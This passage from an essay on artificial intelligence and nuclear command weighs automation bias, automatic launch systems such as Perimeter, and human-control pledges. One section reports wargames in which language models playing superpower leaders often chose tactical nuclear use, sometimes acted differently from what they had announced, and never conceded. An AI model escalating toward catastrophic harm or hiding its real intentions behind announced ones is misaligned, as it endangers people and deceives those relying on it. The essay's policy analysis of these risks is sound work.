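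Too little trust can also do harm. Horowitz expects attitudes to a new military technology to pass through three periods. At first people trust it too much, and automation bias is the main danger. After some disappointments they trust it too little. Eventually, with experience, they learn how far to trust it. He compares the second period with the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better designs that were available. In a nuclear crisis, officers in the second period might ignore a program that had correctly identified a false alarm. The same software could therefore make nuclear war more likely in one decade and less likely in another, so Horowitz thinks both the optimists and the pessimists may be right.

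Horowitz's model fits launch detection better than attack assessment. Operators can compare a detection program with hundreds of known launches and learn when to rely on it. They can't do this for nuclear attacks, so their trust in attack assessment might never settle at the right level. Horowitz suggests that a little too much doubt might be useful in detecting missile attacks, to guard against automation bias.

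Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, offers a way to decide case by case. According to Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a nuclear use of AI is less risky the more of these conditions it meets:

- Mistakes would have small consequences.
- Companies are already developing something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- They can compare it with a clear right answer.
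- The rest of the system works without the AI.
- Something can prevent the worst results of a failure.

Using AI to predict which parts of a missile need replacing does well on this test, but using it to assess an attack in a few minutes does badly, because a mistake could kill millions, there is hardly any time for review, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. Engineers could meet the fifth condition by keeping the existing warning process running alongside the AI, although officers would then have to decide which to believe if the two disagreed.

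Lin also argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains just what sensors would report in a real attack. This depends on where the AI gets its data. The test scenario was in the warning computers, while the satellite and radar stations had detected nothing. An AI that read only the computers would have made this mistake, but one connected directly to the stations could have detected the contradiction, as the duty staff did when they called the stations.

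Lin argues that the risk of using AI in warning systems also depends on how a government plans to respond to a warning, and that a false warning is most dangerous for a country that may launch on warning.

### Errors from outside the nuclear system

Even a government that kept AI out of its warning system could receive AI-generated errors from elsewhere. Shanahan, who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries about false confidence in information from ordinary intelligence and conventional forces. Suppose one program wrongly labels several trucks in drone video as missile launchers. A second program counts the launchers and reports that a rival is dispersing its forces, and a language model summarises the report for an adviser. When the president hears that the rival appears to be preparing for war, nobody in the room may know that AI was involved, or that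 three apparently separate reports came from one mistake.

Such an error would do damage by distorting leaders' view of the political context. If it persuaded them that the chance of attack had risen from one in a million to one in 1,000, they would think an alarm was 91 per cent likely to be real, rather than about 1 per cent, even if the warning system was working exactly as designed.

Shanahan wants agencies to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants studies of how errors could spread between systems. Although Cotton is an advocate and Shanahan a critic, Cotton had already called for research into the same danger in his 2024 speech.

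### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when the models make the decisions. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. The crises included disputes over alliances and resources, fear of a first strike and threats to a regime's survival.

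On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

The scenario set a deadline in 12 games and no deadline in nine. Only the last column of the table includes the three games that models played against copies of themselves.

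| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Share of games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed most when given a deadline. It was usually restrained without one, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games, but it used them in every game with a deadline. In one scenario it held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign just before time ran out, which the accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and only once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

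Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns rather than the time to think, so a model could reason as carefully on the last turn as on the first. They gave a losing side a known point after which its loss would be final. This resembles use-or-lose pressure more than a short decision window. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came as part of particular scenarios, so the games can't fully separate a deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

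The results are weak evidence about real command for other reasons too. Each win rate comes from four to eight games, so one different result would change it by 12 to 25 percentage points. The models played invented leaders, one of them inclined to take risks, in a game where nobody could die, and their choices took effect without going through any officials. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all three models, and because the three differed from one another, there is little reason to expect their successors to play the same way.

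The games are more directly relevant to a proposal to use AI as an adviser. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to build models that predict how an enemy would react to a strike. In his made-up example, a program estimates that if US forces destroyed a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons, the chance of a nuclear strike would be 10 per cent on Guam and 2 per cent on Hawaii. Commanders would consider this estimate alongside other information.

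Payne's models were often good at this kind of prediction, until a deadline approached. In the game where GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would mobilise its conventional forces rather than use nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 chose its nuclear campaign that turn. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can. But Payne tested only how well the models predicted one another, and there have been no nuclear wars with China against which to test the percentages in Peters's example.

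## Automatic launch and the promises to keep humans in control

An automatic launch system would take over the president's decision, not just advise on it. Short decision windows are the main reason anyone has wanted one. If a missile from a nearby submarine could kill a leader before the briefing ends, an enemy might hope to strike first and escape retaliation. A government can deter such an attack by planning to fire on warning, by letting officers fire if the leader dies, or by building a machine that passes on the authority to fire or even gives the order.

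### The Soviet Perimeter system

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built such a machine, called Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, the leaders were presumed dead, and the system transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

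On this account, somebody first had to activate the system, and the official in the bunker had to give the final order to launch. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, describes a more automatic version that would apparently have fired the remaining arsenal itself. Ford, a former senior US arms control official, believes Russia still has Perimeter in service. Outsiders cannot inspect the system to check which description is right.

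Perimeter could launch only after detecting explosions, so a false radar or satellite warning could not have triggered it alone. Soviet veterans told the journalist Nicholas Thompson in 2009 that it was built partly for this reason. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch on Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. If they were right, automation gave Soviet leaders more time to decide, though no known crisis has tested this. But Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Soviet leaders built it because they did not trust their own people to use the weapons.

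Russian officials have said little about the system. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in 2011 that it was on duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump. Neither he nor Karakaev mentioned AI. After Medvedev's remark, Trump announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

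In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued in War on the Rocks that the United States might need a dead hand of its own. They wrote that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones were leaving so little time to respond that a first strike might cripple the American command system before a president could act. They proposed "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", with the responses chosen in advance. They renewed the proposal in 2024.

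Unlike Perimeter, a system meant to respond before the command network is destroyed must act on warnings, so it would be exposed to false alarms like those that people caught in 1979, 1980 and 1983. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators mostly fed it data that fitted their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet forces raised the readiness of their nuclear weapons during a NATO exercise.

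An enemy might also hack the system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which many players who had a cyber exploit against their opponent's nuclear command system used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with the exploit launched a nuclear attack.

McGuire thinks the United States would gain very little from automation. American crews train to carry out a valid order, and the government has planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also gave military commanders authority to launch in some circumstances. Like a dead hand, delegation is meant to allow retaliation after leaders are killed, but it leaves a person to judge whether an attack has happened. It also creates a risk that an officer will fire without good reason.

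### Are automated threats more believable?

A government might also automate launch to frighten an opponent. A threat of nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear standoffs to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether handing the launch decision to a computer has a similar effect.

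The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Every participant first read an ambiguous warning that did not mention nuclear use, then an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO attacked those forces with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version of the explicit threat, Putin would decide whether to fire, while in the other an AI system would fire automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Members of the public read one version, and members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

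In the first survey, making the threat explicit raised the share of the public who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon from 35 to 56 per cent, and lowered support for crossing Putin's line from 54 to 45 per cent. The table shows the additional effect of automating an explicit threat.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
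|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would fire if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | higher | no clear difference |
| Opposition to crossing the line | higher | no clear difference | higher |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | more than 13 points higher | higher | no clear difference |

In the first survey, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line when a computer would decide, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin would. Among MPs, support for crossing it was about 9 percentage points lower under the automated threat, even though they put the chance of nuclear use at almost the same level with Putin in charge (38.5 per cent) as with the computer (39.1 per cent). Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for a machine, or thought that backing down from one would be easier to explain to voters.

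Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a later article for a general audience, that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The MPs' answers support only the second claim. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would find it hard to prove that its system was on, and its opponents might suspect a hidden override.

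Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation, but their results suggest that a reckless government could see some advantage in it. Automation would leave the leader no time to decide. In the scenario, a mistaken report of one NATO aircraft could start a nuclear war before Putin heard about it.

### What governments have promised

The usual safeguard against such a system is a promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning nothing happens until a person acts. McGuire recalls suggesting a pledge on nuclear decisions at the White House in mid-2021, when Pentagon officials thought the idea strange. He says it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because the officials had more pressing concerns.

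*AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes the United States' promise to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. Britain and France adopted similar wording the same year as the United States. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warnings and assessments that come before it. But CNAS cautions that such commitments depend on circumstances and might not survive an arms race.

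In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the final choice, so AI could still supply every warning and recommendation that informs it. Pranay Vaddi, then the White House's senior arms control official, told ChinaTalk that "I wouldn't call it an agreement". The two governments had put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. Ford calls it "low-hanging fruit", since few leaders would want to hand over this decision anyway.

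When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they discussed limits on military AI that went beyond nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Bessent, speaking in a television interview, did not define "major", but he said the understanding meant that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. A president could approve a war and let software choose thousands of targets the same day without breaking it. The understanding would therefore do little to slow the kind of conventional war that might put nuclear forces at risk.

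| Promise | Who made it | What it covers | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | No, a later president can change it |
| British and French statements, 2022 | Britain, France | Informing and carrying out nuclear decisions | No, they state national policy |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No, it has no means of verification |
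| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | United States, China | Major military actions, as Bessent described it | No, it rests on the leaders' word |

### The United Nations and REAIM

Countries without nuclear weapons have asked for more than these pledges. The UN General Assembly's Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not start a nuclear launch on their own. Unlike the pledges, it expresses concern that AI could lead to "shortened action and response windows".

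The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, explains several of these votes. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution left out the possible benefits of AI for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan said the resolution ignored risks outside NC3 and differences in how states manage their systems and disclose information about them.

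Three of the governments that voted against the resolution had therefore already promised much of what it demanded. Their objection about benefits may have been sincere, but the resolution also asked for more openness than they had offered, including voluntary reports on how they apply human control. The American government had also become warier of international rules on AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024. The US delegation said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology.

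Resolution 80/23 is not legally binding, but it put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, as WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

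The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced limited agreement among nuclear-armed states. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States and Britain, endorsed a non-binding text that repeated the language about informing and executing nuclear decisions. China attended but did not endorse it. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

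### American law and outside campaigns

A law would be harder to abandon than a presidential policy. In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three House members introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal money for any nuclear launch by an automated system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

Congress has since put softer language into the annual defence act. According to Vaddi, the act encourages AI in decision support, such as combining data from sensors and intelligence. It also directs the Pentagon to make sure AI adds no new risks to strategic forces, and restates the need for a human in the loop. The act refers to "positive human actions" in carrying out nuclear decisions, which Vaddi reads as potentially requiring a person at each stage of execution, so that a regional commander, for example, could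 not leave a delegated decision to software. This language has more force than the international pledges because Congress can question officials and withhold money, but it binds only the United States.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, has also campaigned on the subject. Its 2023 film *Artificial Escalation* imagines AI in military command systems driving the United States and China into nuclear war. Vaddi says FLI's recommendations focus on how governments integrate AI into NC3 and whether the systems are transparent and reliable.

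In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech to Nobel laureates, the group's head, Daryl Kimball, warns that speed could weaken human oversight of the plans behind a decision as well as the decision itself. A promise about the launch order doesn't address oversight of those plans. If software had drafted all of a president's options months earlier, the president might have no time to discover what was missing.

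### China's choice

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it had a small force, stored most warheads separately from missiles, and planned to retaliate only after absorbing an attack. Its leaders could therefore expect to have hours or days to decide, if they and enough missiles survived.

The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving part of its force towards launch on warning, with new silos and warning satellites. A plausible motive is China's long-standing worry that accurate American weapons could destroy most of a small arsenal and missile defences could stop the rest. Beijing regularly dismisses the Pentagon's reports on its forces. If the reports are right, a Chinese leader would face a deadline similar to an American president's, because of a policy choice rather than AI.

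Chinese officials could argue that firing on warning respects the no-first-use promise because the enemy has already fired. But if China fired on a false alarm, it would have used nuclear weapons first by mistake. The Biden–Xi statement would not prevent this, because a person could have made the decision to launch.

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, mainstream Chinese opinion holds that Russia's ambiguous nuclear warnings have already deterred the West from escalating in Ukraine. This is mildly reassuring, because if ambiguous warnings work, there would be little reason to make explicit threats, let alone automate them.

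### A human in the loop can still be rushed

None of the promises in the table guarantees anyone a minimum time to decide. A country could keep all of them even if its president had one minute to decide instead of ten.

Conventional targeting suggests how AI could leave people less time to review each decision. Ford cites a report that an operator of Maven, the system that US forces used in Iran, could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. At that rate, the average time per target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds. A person still approves each target, but Ford worries that under pressure people may become a "rubber stamp". He says he can't judge from outside whether this has happened, and that the software may simply have made operators better at their jobs.

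The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* applies the same concern to nuclear decisions. It questions what human control means if AI shortens decision time so much that people must rely on AI to keep up. Automation bias would make this worse, since a leader in a hurry has the least chance to check the AI's output.

Ford replies by comparing AI with what a president has now, which is a limited set of prepared strikes and a few minutes to choose. If software could quickly show the effect of sparing a city or removing a target, the president might exercise more judgement in the same time. This is a good argument for better options, but it assumes the warning is true.

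The promises are also weakest once nuclear war has begun. McGuire insists a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons but expects "all bets are off" after that. Ford sees some logic in fully autonomous systems that hunt for an enemy's remaining nuclear weapons during an all-out war, but admits this would contradict the Biden–Xi statement. Yet leaders would need time most during a limited nuclear exchange, when they might still stop the fighting.

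### Measures that give leaders more time

Dropping launch on warning would lengthen the decision window most. If a government planned to wait for impact, its leaders would no longer have to decide while the missiles were in flight, and they might have hours to find out what had happened. They would gain the most in an attack from a nearby submarine, when a president would otherwise have no time to decide, according to the earlier estimates.

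The case against promising to wait out an attack before retaliating rests on deterrence. An enemy might see no point in attacking American missile silos if the missiles could be launched before its warheads arrived, but it could plan to destroy missiles it expected to stay there. Retaliating after an attack also requires that someone with the authority to order it survives, along with a way to send the order. Rivals couldn't verify a promise to wait, so they might not relax their own forces in return.

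The United States is better placed to take this risk than most. It has about 400 land-based missiles in 450 silos, each missile carrying one warhead. An attacker is commonly assumed to aim two warheads at each silo, so Russia would have to use about 900 warheads to destroy at most 400, and American submarines could still retaliate. A country that relies more on silos, or doubts that its submarines could survive, would give up more by waiting. But a country that keeps the promise benefits from not acting on its own false alarms, whether or not a rival believes the promise.

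Crisis hotlines are useful mainly before any missile is launched. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. A call could explain a troop movement or a test that might otherwise look like an attack. It would help much less if a leader had only ten minutes to decide, because in that time they would have to reach the other side, get a translation and judge whether to believe a denial.

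Hotlines also work only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to speed up work on military crisis communications and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends fail-safe reviews, regular independent examinations of how nuclear systems could cause accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. It wants them to cover AI in intelligence, cyber operations and targeting as well as in NC3. A review could find a fault like the one that let a test scenario into the live warning computers in 1979 before it causes a false alarm, though it would not give leaders more time to respond to a real attack. A government can carry one out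 without a rival's agreement. The review's value would depend on how much the reviewers could see, including the workings of commercial AI models that the military did not build.
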